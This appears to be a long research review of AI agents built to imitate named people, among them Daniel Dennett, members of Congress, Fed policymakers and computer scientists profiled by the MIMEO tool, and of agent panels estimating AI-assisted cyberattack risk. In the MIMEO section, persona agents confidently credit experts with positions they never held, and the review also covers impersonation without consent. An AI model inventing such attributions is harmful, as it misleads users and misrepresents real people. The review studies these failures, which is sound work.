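When an agent stands for a named person, researchers can compare its answers with that person's own, which they can't do with exam scores. In the best-known attempt, researchers imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who agreed to take part, but their agent didn't use retrieval. Later agents for members of Congress and for the Fed's rate-setting committee did, and their builders also tested them without it.

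### Picking out the real Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on Dennett's writings. The prompt contained only a question from an unnamed interviewer and a label showing that Dennett would reply.

Dennett answered ten questions with a paragraph each. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, the questions included whether dogs and chimpanzees feel pain and what he valued in the work of David Chalmers, another philosopher of mind. The researchers then mixed each of his answers with four from the model and asked people to pick the real one, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

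Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Results* (2022) says the researchers used a mechanical rule to choose the model's answers for the quiz. Hand-picking the best ones would have made the quiz much harder. The researchers cut each output to about the length of Dennett's answer and kept the first four that were long enough and didn't contain the words "Interviewer" or "Dennett". This removed about a third of the outputs. They also standardised the quotation marks and dashes. Schwitzgebel later found three cutting errors among the 40 answers, but dropping those questions would have made no material difference.

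| Judges | People | Questions each | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants with college degrees | 98 | 5 | 24% |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 10 | 48% |
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 10 | 51% |

The researchers had expected the experts to get at least 80%. One expert got nine right and nobody got ten. If experts guessed at random whenever they failed to recognise Dennett's answer, a score of 51% means they recognised it about 39% of the time (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.20 = 0.51). On average, they rated his answers 3.5 out of 5 for likeness to Dennett and the model's 2.3. But each question included four of the model's answers, any of which could seem more convincing than the real one.

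The hardest question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett wrote that today's smart machines don't have beliefs because they aren't autonomous agents, and joked that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five of the 25 experts chose his answer. The most popular answer, chosen by eleven, came from the model and contradicted Dennett by claiming that some existing robots already have beliefs. It cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose work Dennett often mentioned.

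Their mistake was understandable, because some of Dennett's early work can be read as willing to attribute beliefs to machines, and he told Schwitzgebel he wished he had added a sentence to his answer. A person's short reply on one day can be a poor guide to their considered view. The model also made errors that a careful reader could catch. One of its answers on free will described the book *Freedom Evolves* as coming out next year, although Dennett had published it in 2003.

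Some people who heard the results suspected that the model was copying Dennett, which would mean the experts had recognised his real words. *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022), another post by Schwitzgebel, reports two checks. Plagiarism software flagged no passage as similar to the training texts. A direct search found only five shared strings of seven or more words, all of them book titles or stock phrases. The model was evidently composing new sentences, though they could still paraphrase Dennett's writing.

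The quiz used single written answers with no follow-up, as Collins's test among the physicists did. Schwitzgebel had no doubt that experts would soon have noticed the difference in a longer exchange. All four alternatives came from the specially trained model, so the scores also don't measure how much that training added to what GPT-3 already knew about a famous philosopher.

### What the retrieved words add

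Helm and colleagues compared agents with the members of Congress they imitated, using Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and an archive of more than 3 million tweets. They measured detectability, or how easily a classifier can separate an agent's text from the real person's. On average, detectability fell when the prompt named the member, and fell again when it included one of the member's earlier tweets. The search chose the earlier tweet most similar to the one the agent had to complete. If the search used the full text of the tweet to be completed, the agent got a hint about the ending that it wouldn't have in real use.

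Helm and Dassori measured the effect more fully with their agents for seventeen Fed policymakers. The base model was GPT-4o mini. Every agent kept its member's biography while they varied the number of retrieved statements from none to five, which leaves little doubt about what caused the change:

| Measure | Biography only | Biography and three statements | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiability (average recall) | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.06 by guessing |
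| Detectability | about 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.15 between two real samples |

When the agents had only biographies, a classifier could barely tell whose agent had written an answer, and it did worse than guessing for five of the seventeen. An official biography lists degrees and posts, which gives the model little basis for answering differently for each policymaker. With three retrieved statements, even the least recognisable agent had a recall of 0.30. A profile written from memory would have been a tougher comparison than a biography, but the study didn't include one.

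Detectability rose sharply with the amount the agents had to write. They had to finish real statements that the researchers had held back, and they saw the first half of each. When agents with three retrieved statements saw only the first quarter, detectability was 0.53, about the same as for biography-only agents that saw half. When the agents with retrieved statements saw three-quarters, it was 0.18.

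The retrieved statements may also have been very similar to the hidden ones. The collection contains about 28 statements per document, and speakers repeat themselves. If statements from the same speech stayed in the collection, an agent could sometimes finish a sentence by paraphrasing a nearby one. Withholding whole speeches from the collection would be a stricter test.

### Why a bigger collection did not help

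The agent that was easiest to identify, that of Kansas City Fed president Jeffrey Schmid, also had the fewest statements to draw on. It had 83, and the classifier recognised 93% of its answers. The agent of Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed until May 2026, had 9,855 statements, but the classifier recognised only about 30% of its answers. Across all seventeen agents, those with more statements tended to be harder to identify (Kendall's τ = −0.37, p = 0.04).

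Helm and Dassori suggest that the classifier struggles to pick out some agents because the real people express similar views. The chair and the governors have the largest collections but are usually closely aligned, and Powell, as chair, has to speak for the whole committee. An agent that sounds like the consensus may therefore be imitating him well, even if the classifier can't easily identify it.

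The way retrieval works probably contributes too. Each prompt has room for three statements, however many are stored. Thirty questions therefore need 90 statements, and Schmid's agent had only 83, so it had to repeat some. Powell's agent could use new statements every time. Repeating a few themes makes an agent easy to recognise, whether or not the real Schmid is so repetitive.

Detectability had no clear relation to the size of the collection or to identifiability. An agent could be distinctive without passing for its member, or pass for its member without being distinctive. But all these comparisons are between different people. Nobody tested Powell's agent with only a random tenth of his statements to see how much worse it did, so the results don't show that adding text about one person is useless.

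The age of the text can matter more than the amount. For Mary Daly, Neel Kashkari and Thomas Barkin, who run three of the regional Fed banks, the collection had only meeting transcripts, which ended in 2020 because the Fed releases them after a five-year delay. Kashkari's agent had 1,144 statements, but none from the period of high inflation that followed. Their later speeches are public, but the software that gathered the texts didn't yet cover them.

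### From words to positions and votes

Helm and Dassori next asked whether the agents took the right positions relative to each other. They averaged the embeddings of each agent's answers to 30 questions, then measured how far this average lay along a line from five typical dovish statements to five typical hawkish ones. For sixteen members, they compared this order with the members' reputations in news coverage.

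The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a Kendall's τ of 0.63. Sixteen people make 120 pairs, of which about 98 were in the same order in both rankings and 22 were reversed. But averaging the embeddings of everything in a member's collection, with no agent, also scored 0.63. Helm and Dassori point out that a reputation is a summary of a career, so an average over the whole career should match it almost automatically.

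The agents got more out of a few statements than the search alone could. The retrieved statements alone gave a τ of only 0.23 to 0.32, which chance could explain. The search finds statements on the right topic, but the agent has to use them to answer a question, such as whether low inflation should take priority over employment. This probably explains the difference, because the answer expresses a side more plainly than the statements do.

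Questions about what a member values, such as the balance between prices and jobs, were much more revealing than questions about timing and tactics. Used one at a time, the first kind gave an average τ of 0.30 and the second gave 0.16. This is a problem for predicting votes, since the members mostly share the same goals and a vote is about what to do now.

Helm and colleagues tried to predict real votes in Congress. For each of 13 bills, ChatGPT wrote 20 questions and the agents answered in the form of tweets. A classifier then predicted each member's vote from the known votes of the members whose agents had given the most similar answers. Its median accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.62 when it used the retrieved tweets instead of the agents' answers.

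The researchers conclude that the model turned tweets with little bearing on a vote into text that revealed much more about it. The agents' prompts also contained the member's name, which could also explain the result. Llama-3 can probably link many of these names to a party, and party predicts most votes. The retrieved tweets had no such label, and the vote test didn't include agents given only a name.

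Predicting that every member would vote with their party was sometimes more accurate than using the agents. Helm and colleagues suggest that some members vote with their leaders against their own policy preference when the outcome is already clear. The agents were more accurate than party-line predictions on bills where party was a poor guide to votes, which is better evidence for them. A faithful agent would also be most useful when a member breaks with the party.

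### Did the agents predict the Fed, or remember it?

To predict interest rates, Helm and Dassori briefed the Fed agents on the economy before each meeting, asked them the 30 questions again, and averaged their positions into an index. A simple classifier, fitted only to earlier meetings, used the index to predict a raise, hold or cut. The table compares its accuracy over the 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025 with that of several alternatives. The Taylor rule is a standard formula that sets the rate from inflation and the state of the economy.

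| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Repeat the previous decision | 0.78 |
| Index from all the agents | 0.69 |
| Index from the chair's agent alone | 0.69 |
| Retrieved statements, with no written answers | 0.56 |
| Ask the agents to vote | 0.53 |
| Taylor rule | 0.53 |
| Classifier fitted to the economic figures | 0.50 |
| Always predict a hold | 0.47 |

The index was right at 22 meetings, while always predicting a hold was right at 15. Predicting a repeat of the previous decision did better overall than the index, but it could not catch any of the seven changes of direction, and the index caught two. The index recognised rises well but missed all six cuts.

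GPT-4o mini's training data runs to late 2023, so it could already have included many of these decisions. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) found in *FOMC In Silico* that the larger GPT-4o can often recall the Fed's past decisions when asked directly. Helm and Dassori's strict dating of the retrieved texts prevents leaks through the documents but doesn't affect what the model learned in training.

For meetings after the training data ended, the index only matched the accuracy of always predicting a hold. It succeeded on the period's eleven rises, which had all happened by July 2023, early enough that the model could have read about them in training and memory could have helped. It failed on the six cuts, which all came in 2024 and 2025, too late for the model to have read about them.

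Memory isn't the only explanation. Helm and Dassori think a single scale from dovish to hawkish can't separate a cut from a hold when rates are already high, because a policymaker can favour a small cut and still want rates high enough to restrain inflation. The index also tracked the level of the rate about eight meetings later more closely than the rate at the same meeting (τ = 0.84 compared with 0.42), and this lead persisted after the training data ended. Some lead is natural, since the Fed moves in steps and a worried committee takes months to reach the rate it wants, but the index led the rate by more than inflation figures alone did.

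The index depended on the briefing, which suggests that the agents were responding to the economy. But the briefing gave the date as well as the economic figures, so removing it also removed a cue to memory. Giving the agents the same figures with no date, or a false one, would show whether they were responding to the figures or relying on memory.

Seok, Wen and colleagues (2024) had met the same problem in *MiniFed*, an earlier simulation of the Fed's eight meetings in 2018. Five agents, again using GPT-4o mini, played named voters who read Fed reports on the economy, debated and voted. The model correctly answered a question about what car dealers in the Cleveland area had reported that autumn, which suggested that it had been trained on the meeting documents. Seok and colleagues then told it to forget the meeting. Its next answer was mostly wrong, so they adopted the instruction as their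 safeguard. But such an instruction doesn't remove anything a model learned in training, so the wrong answer may have been role-play.

The agents' role descriptions could also give away the answer. Powell's description for the May 2018 meeting said he favored keeping rates unchanged, which is what the committee did. MiniFed matched six of the eight decisions, but in hindsight they were easy to predict, because the Fed alternated between holding and raising rates all year. FedSight AI, from Hou and colleagues, later beat MiniFed by getting 15 of 16 decisions right, compared with the 12 it would have got by repeating the previous decision each time.

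Kazinnik and Sinclair offer the best evidence so far against simple recall. They simulated 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026, using agents for the voting members. The average error was 8.2 basis points (0.082 percentage points) for meetings before the model's training data ended in October 2023 and 9.1 for later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest errors came at well-known emergency meetings whose outcomes the model could recall when asked, so it wasn't simply repeating outcomes it remembered.

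However, their agents also read recent news and members' latest speeches, and Fed officials usually signal a decision before they make it. A careful newspaper reader could often predict the decision without imitating anyone. In the April 2026 runs, the agent playing Kevin Warsh was also told that he thought current conditions warranted rate cuts, so a vote to cut would have shown only that the agent followed its description.

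### One good committee, several poor members

Even a perfect record of predicting the committee's decisions would be weak evidence that any one member's agent was faithful. In Helm and Dassori's study, the chair's agent alone predicted as well as all the agents together, although it was among the hardest to identify. The committee score would barely have changed whether the other agents were excellent or poor imitations. Having the agents vote, as members do, gave 17 correct predictions out of 32, only two more than always predicting a hold.

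MiniFed recorded each agent's vote, so the agents can be compared directly with the real members. The chair's and vice-chair's agents matched their real counterparts at about 86% and 88% of meetings, but the other three did so at only 75%, 50% and 37.5%. The real members were unanimous every time, and half the decisions were holds, so an agent that always voted to hold would have scored 50%. The group still got three-quarters of the decisions right, even though one of its agents scored at that level and another scored below it.

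Real policymakers seldom dissent, so the few votes that distinguish one member from another are the most useful for testing an agent. Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack pressed for a rate rise in October 2026, and both have agents in Helm and Dassori's collection, with 731 and 180 statements respectively. GPT-4o mini's training ended long before that meeting, so it could not have learned the outcome. If these two agents capture how Cook and Hammack differ from their colleagues, the agents should have been the readiest to raise rates when given only what was public the day before.

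## Do facts, manner and judgement all carry over from a specialist's published work?

The studies of Congress and the Fed mostly judged agents by their wording and by votes that a model could partly guess from a name or party. Kassis separately tested whether a specialist's published work changes the facts an agent can give, how it sounds and what it decides, using MIMEO, Kassis's open-source tool for compiling a named person's public work into a file that an agent loads. The facts carried over well. The manner carried over too, but no better than from a profile a model wrote from memory. The tests of judgement were too easy to show a difference.

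### How MIMEO builds a profile

The user types a name, and the tool works through eight stages:

1. A model checks whether the name could refer to several people. If so, the user picks one.
2. The tool searches the web for eight kinds of material, including talks, interviews and letters. If it finds more than 25 sources, a model keeps the ones it rates as most central to the person's public record.
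3. The tool stores the text of each source, or sometimes only an excerpt.
4. A model extracts labelled items from each text, such as principles, rules of thumb, quotations and mistakes the person warns against.
5. The tool merges items that repeat each other.
6. It looks for each quotation in the stored text and drops any it can't find.
7. A model writes the file.
8. A model marks the draft out of ten against a checklist and revises it, usually no more than twice. The tool keeps the draft with the best mark.

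The marks in the final stage are weak evidence of quality because the model grades its own work. When Kassis skipped the merging stage for three people, the model wrote from about twice as many items, but the drafts got the same marks.

The quotation check has more effect, rejecting 41 of 311 extracted quotations (13.2%) across eight builds. The share ranged from none for one person to 28% for another. When Kassis rebuilt three profiles without the check, two of their 36 quotations were invented, both attributed to living people. With the check on, all 34 quotations matched a stored text. But a match doesn't prove that the person said the words, which could be an interviewer's. The tool also accepts near matches, so a quotation could presumably lose a "not" and still pass.

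### Four people, four set-ups

Kassis tested profiles of four well-known computer scientists: Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton, Kaiming He and Jeff Dean. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, worked with no file, a one-line persona of about 33 words, a profile that a Gemini model had written from memory, or the MIMEO file. The same Gemini model wrote the MIMEO files in a similar format and length, so the two kinds of profile differed mainly in their sources. For questions of fact, Kassis added keyword search over the MIMEO files' source texts.

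Several AI models marked the answers, which is why most of these results are ranges:

| Set-up | Obscure questions right, of 20 (main grader) | Wrong positions attributed, of 20 | Expert recognised, short prompts | Expert recognised, with task material | Planted faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No file | 8 | 0 | | | 95–97% |
| One-line persona | 5 | 1–3 | 67–83% | 42–67% | 94–96% |
| From-memory profile | 9 | 3–4 | 71–96% | 54–83% | 96–97% |
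| MIMEO file | 20 | 0 | 63–92% | 50–63% | 95–96% |
| Keyword search | 17 | 0–1 | | | |

Kassis, the paper's only author, wrote the tasks and answer keys and works at K-Dense, the company that publishes MIMEO. Many of the results are unfavourable to the tool, so the small sample seems a bigger concern than bias in its favour. The main tests cover four famous people from one field, with one profile of each and one agent model.

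### Facts

Half of the 40 factual questions were about widely repeated remarks, and the agent did well on these in every set-up. The other 20 were about remarks that appeared in only one of the collected texts, and 19 of these questions asked for a quotation or a phrase. The agent answered all 20 correctly with the MIMEO file and at most ten without sources, regardless of the grader.

The perfect score follows from the design, because each answer key was one of the extracted items the model had used to write the file. A fairer test would use questions from someone who knew the expert's work but had not seen those items.

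Keyword search is a more informative comparison because it had access to the same texts. It got 15 to 17 questions right, depending on the grader, and MIMEO was right on all three to five questions where the two differed. If the two methods were equally good, each of those questions would be like a coin toss. Five tosses all land the same way one time in 16, and three do so one time in four. The result is therefore too weak to show that compiling a profile works better than keyword search, even with questions that favoured the profile.

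Kassis also tested three less famous researchers, Martha White, Zachary Lipton and Linda Griffith. The agent answered 17 of 18 obscure questions with the MIMEO file and six or seven without sources. Kassis had expected sources to matter more for people the model knew less about. The gap was similar to the one for the famous four, though the margin of error was wide.

On the 20 obscure questions about the famous four, the plain agent left the question open when it didn't know, and it never credited an expert with a position other than the documented one. The two ungrounded personas credited experts with the wrong position on one to four questions, depending on the persona and the grader. For example, when Kassis asked what Kaiming He considered the most important discovery of deep learning, both answered residual connections, the technique He is best known for. In the source, He had said it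 was that what a network learns can transfer to other tasks. When asked for Karpathy's line about which mental work people can delegate, both said people can't delegate thinking, which is the reverse of what he said.

Telling a model that it is Kaiming He probably makes "I don't know" seem out of character, so it gives the answer that He's reputation suggests. The mistake about He is the milder of the two, because he could have praised residual connections elsewhere. The sample is also small, so luck could have affected the result. Kassis points out that all four graders recorded the same pattern, which rules out one eccentric grader as the cause. But they all marked the same answers, so the pattern could still come from an unlucky set of questions. Still, this is the only measure on which the MIMEO file clearly beat the from-memory profile without the questions giving it an advantage.

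### Manner

To test manner, Kassis gave the agent six short requests for advice, such as a research agenda for a three-person laboratory or guidance for a new doctoral student. Four AI judges then picked the expert from four shuffled names, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They were usually correct, but for every judge the from-memory profile was at least as recognisable as the MIMEO file. The judges probably relied on well-known traits, which a model can reproduce without any sources.

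Kassis then attached about 7,000 characters of task material to the same requests, including constraints, measurements and competing considerations. Recognition fell by 23 percentage points with the MIMEO file, 20 with the one-line persona and 18 with the from-memory profile. It fell on all six tasks, a result that would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The judges also had to read the extra material, which may explain some of the drop. On engineering tasks that came with their own materials, judges recognised the MIMEO expert in only 25% to 31% of answers, which is close to guessing.

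A fainter persona may be just as faithful an imitation. As Kassis notes, Sutton has distinctive things to say about an AI research agenda but less about the design of a software interface. The real Sutton might also sound much like any other engineer when reviewing an interface. Checking this would require the four people's own answers to the same tasks, which the study didn't have.

### Judgement

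The first test of judgement used four engineering tasks, such as reviewing code or investigating a slowdown, with 21 planted faults in total. The plain agent found 95% to 97% of the faults, which left almost no room for a profile to improve the score. The second test had 16 scenarios, each calling for a decision based on a principle from one expert's work. In one, a 100-layer network was failing to train, and the agent had to choose between tuning it further and redesigning it with residual connections. Every set-up, including the plain agent, scored 94% to 100%.

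The experts' fame probably made the second test easier. Residual connections were new when He and colleagues proposed them, but they are now standard, so a model can recommend them without a file on He. If a specialist's best ideas have spread through the field, a test based on those ideas can't distinguish that specialist's judgement from everyone else's.

Counting how many planted faults an agent finds also measures its accuracy, not how faithfully it imitates Karpathy. Nobody knows how many of the 21 he would find, which he would raise first or which he would consider not worth fixing.

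### Four judges of what "sounds like the expert"

Kassis also asked the four judges which of two answers, one from MIMEO and one from an ungrounded persona, better reflected the expert's publicly documented way of reasoning. The judges saw each of the 112 pairs twice, the second time with the answers in reverse order.

| Judge | Share of the vote for MIMEO | Same verdict after the swap, engineering tasks | Same verdict after the swap, short prompts |
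|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 37% | 58% | 88% |
| Grok 4.6 | 41% | 72% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 42% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51% | 54% | 79% |

Claude and Grok significantly preferred the ungrounded answers, while the other two judges had no clear preference. A researcher who used only Claude as the judge would have concluded that adding sources made the agent less like the person, while one who used only GPT-5.6 would have concluded that sources made no difference. The judges agreed far more when they had an answer key.

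Kassis suggests this may be because the judge has none of the expert's writing to refer to, so it compares each answer with what it learned about the person in training. An answer that another model wrote from similar training will then look right, while an accurate but little-known detail may look out of character. The experiment didn't test this explanation. If it is correct, this kind of judging penalises agents for using the obscure material that retrieval is supposed to supply.

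### Where models still fall short of specialists

Other researchers have made tests of judgement hard enough to leave a gap between models and people. They mostly tested models without personas, so their results show the size of the gap but not whether adding a profile could close it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The discussions showed that sometimes one researcher had misread the proposal, but that they also disagreed about how well a technique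 would work and how to weigh importance against feasibility.

Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs in which one researcher had strong confidence after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, chance can move a score by about ten points either way, so 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. The other models' scores were all within the range that guessing could produce.

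The human figure is also uncertain. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from two people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures describe pairs chosen because somebody had a clear preference, and researchers would agree much less on ordinary pairs. An agent standing in for one of the ten would also need to reproduce that person's preferences on contested pairs, most of which the selection removed.

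Part of the models' trouble was that they often focused on how well each proposal answered its question, which the scoring instructions told everyone not to do. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. When specialists would overrule a model for a reason like this, a better prompt might improve the model without any information about the specialists.

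In one variation, Baig and colleagues added examples of the researchers' earlier preferences to the models' scoring instructions, which is fairly close to giving an agent a record of past decisions. The examples raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 48% to 54% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggested that they were often just checking which techniques a researcher liked. An agent with a compiled profile could make the same mistake by treating a stated preference as a rule and missing the reasons behind it.

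A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave both the researchers and Fable 5 too little to work with. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The benchmark may therefore measure agreement with specialists' first impressions more than with their considered views.

*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) describes a test better suited to imitation of one person. Each method gets 15 comparisons from a real researcher and has to predict that researcher's choice on ten other pairs of proposals. A prediction counts only if it is right with the proposals in both orders, so a model that always picks the first proposal scores zero. Seven researchers with ten test pairs each are enough for a rough comparison of methods, but too few to show much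 about how well a method imitates any one researcher.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A high benchmark score therefore does not guarantee that a model's work will meet the standard expected of human staff.

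### The people behind the profiles

Builders are already distributing profiles of real people without evidence that the agents decide as those people would. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for preserving a colleague's knowledge after they leave. The tool reads material such as chat logs, emails and code reviews, then writes one document about how the person works and another about how they communicate. The first might list what they check in a code review, and the second might describe how bluntly they object. An agent can load either document or both.

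A company could test this separation by giving the agent cases that the colleague had already decided and checking whether either document alone, or only the two together, reproduced the decisions. Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the three versions but haven't done it. They don't claim that the files reproduce a person or improve anyone's work. By late May 2026 their public gallery listed 215 files from 165 contributors. The tool also has settings for public figures and for personal relationships, and the relationship settings can draw on private messages from people who never agreed to be imitated.

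Users can correct a file by typing something like "he would not say that". The tool then records the situation, the wrong response and the right one, and keeps the old version in case the change was a mistake. These corrections could add knowledge that the colleague never wrote down. But the person making them may be a former teammate with their own view of the colleague, and Zhou et al. warn that corrections can introduce the editor's bias.

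Some executives and professors have commissioned AI doubles of themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), Jeremy Allaire, who runs the digital currency company Circle, built one from his interviews, writing and internal messages. More than 1,000 employees can consult it before they take an idea to him. The podcaster Lenny Rachitsky has a double that holds about 100 conversations a day. It runs on software from Delphi, a start-up unrelated to the Delphi method.

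These owners have at least consented, and they know their views well enough to notice many errors. But the evidence that the doubles are faithful is mostly the owners' impressions. Allaire was impressed by how well his double captured the way he thinks and writes, but that impression doesn't separate judgement from manner. Some mistakes would also be hard for him to see. If the double discourages an employee from pursuing an idea that Allaire would have liked, he may never hear about it. Lou Shipley, who teaches at Harvard Business School, offered students meetings with his double, but they wanted to meet him instead. Their preference is weak evidence about the quality of the imitation, since students may want things from a meeting that no imitation can give them.

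The writing assistant Grammarly imitated people without their consent. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) reports that its "expert review" feature offered paying users feedback "inspired" by well-known writers and scholars, including Stephen King and Steven Pinker. Some of the scholars were dead. The company withdrew the feature in March 2026 after complaints, including one that it misrepresented experts' views. The investigative journalist Julia Angwin filed a proposed class action the same day, according to Gizmodo's *Grammarly allegedly misappropriated names of journalists, says class action suit*. The suit puts the damages at more than $5 million, according to FlowingData's *Class action lawsuit for Grammarly* (2026).

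Shishir Mehrotra, who heads Grammarly's parent company, said the feature drew on publicly available information from other companies' language models. Pixel Envy's *Grammarly Is Facing a Class Action Lawsuit* quotes this statement and a promise to give experts "real control" over how the feature represents them. If Mehrotra meant that the models relied on what they had learned in training, the feature resembled Kassis's from-memory profiles, which attributed wrong positions to experts on three or four of 20 obscure questions.

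Using sources reduces that risk but doesn't mean the person has consented. Kassis's public gallery has profiles of 22 people, most of them living, and they have no way to review, correct or remove their profiles. Kassis calls this an unresolved defect and recommends that any hosted service name a contact, publish a response time, show its corrections and remove profiles promptly on request. For one little-known person in the gallery, about a third of the sources were directory pages and one belonged to a newspaper writer with the same name. The quotation check couldn't catch the mistaken identity, because a quotation from the wrong person still matches its source.

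The person profiled would have spotted it at once. But people's corrections could also make a profile less faithful. Anna Holm, the invented central banker, might well delete a line saying that she votes to hold interest rates whenever unemployment has risen for three months, because she doesn't think of herself as following such a rule. The line would still predict her votes better than her speeches do.

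## Do simulated panels reach the same estimates as panels of specialists?

Because individual errors can cancel in a group, researchers have tried panels of agents on work usually done by committees of specialists, such as estimating the risk of a cyberattack or forecasting inflation. The agents' combined answers often come close to the human ones. But the agents disagree with each other much less than people do, and their personas seem to contribute little.

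### The Delphi method with agents

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Between rounds, a facilitator writes the panel a summary without names, so that nobody defers to a senior colleague. A three-round study typically takes three to four months. Several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years for a 1990 safety assessment of five American nuclear plants.

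In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz used language models in every role, including the facilitator's. In round r, the estimate from panellist j is

q̂ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ = M(Q, E, πⱼ, F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾)

Q is the quantity to estimate, E is the evidence in the briefing, πⱼ is the panellist's persona, M is the base model, and F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾ is the summary of the previous round, which is empty in round one. The panel's answer is the mean or median of its members' final estimates.

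Only the persona input in the brackets varies between panellists, so the agents can differ only because of their personas or because the model answers a little differently each time. For a human panel, M would have to vary too, since no two members have the same training and experience.

The five personas for cybersecurity questions were a defensive specialist, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. One complete two-round study with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

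### Estimates that someone can check

The hidden success rates that Lorenz and Fritz used to check calibration came from three sets of hacking tasks. Panels of five agents estimated them much better than a simple average did:

| Test | Correlation with the true rates (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1) | Average error in points | Error from guessing the average of the other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
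| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

The BountyBench correlations overstate how well the agents rank AI systems. The test covers three kinds of task, and AI systems are far better at patching software flaws than at detecting them. An agent whose estimates reflect this difference will get a high correlation even if it can't rank the systems. Within each kind of task, the correlation was 0.71.

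Hiding the names of the AI systems and tests left correlations of only 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Restoring only the description of the test barely helped, while restoring the names of the AI systems brought back most of the accuracy. One agent that saw the names reasoned that GPT-4o was probably weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but stronger than o3-mini, and put GPT-4o's score between theirs, whereas the same agent looked for a pattern in the numbers when the names were hidden.

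The agents did more than repeat published scores from memory. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall the Cybench results without showing them any other scores, GPT-5.1's average error was 18.9 points and Claude's was 13.4. The models did have rough information about how capable each system was, but that is the kind of background a specialist would also use.

The agents were less good at judging their own uncertainty. Each gave a range of plausible values, but those ranges contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

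No human panel made these predictions, so the results show how accurate the agents were but not how closely they match human specialists. The agents also answered only once, without feedback, so this part of the study tested their knowledge but not the Delphi procedure.

### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies in which human specialists had given estimates. In the first, led by Malcolm Murray of the AI risk organisation SaferAI, security experts estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with an AI model's help. The chance without AI was set at 25%. The experts considered five models, each able to solve a harder task than the last.

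Two human panels had answered these questions, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from human Panel A by 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. Both simulated panels were therefore closer to Panel A than the other human panel was.

This comparison favors Claude. Panel B's estimates were mostly lower than Panel A's, while Claude's were mostly higher, so Claude's panel could have been as much as 29 points from Panel B. GPT-5.1's panel must have been at least 11 points from Panel B. An agent panel can match one group of specialists well and another poorly, and a study with a single human panel would not show this.

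The agents and the human panels disagreed most about a task called Unbreakable. The agents estimated a 51% to 61% chance of success with a model that could solve it, while the human panels estimated 30% to 39%. The study ranked tasks by how long the fastest human team took, and the human experts noticed that this time made Unbreakable look harder than it was. The agents may have accepted the ranking without question.

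The second study was Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change ten quantities in a model of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a company's data and demand payment. The agents came close to the human medians on probabilities but not on open-ended counts. These are the final medians for the most capable AI considered:

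| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attacks per year (the two multiplied) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Claude's panel implies about 13 times as many attacks as the human panel. Two panels can differ more on counts than on probabilities, which can't go above 100%, and multiplying two counts makes the gap much wider.

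The agents' written reasons don't explain the gap. Both simulated panels mentioned the same obstacles to growth in the number of attackers, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, at similar rates. But GPT-5.1's reasons described the most capable AI as something like an experienced assistant, while Claude's said it would let many more people do the technical side of the work.

### The ransom question

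The agents also gave much lower estimates of the average ransom than the human experts did. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. But the question was about the average across all successful attacks, which would include victims who pay nothing. On that reading, the starting figure is 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000.

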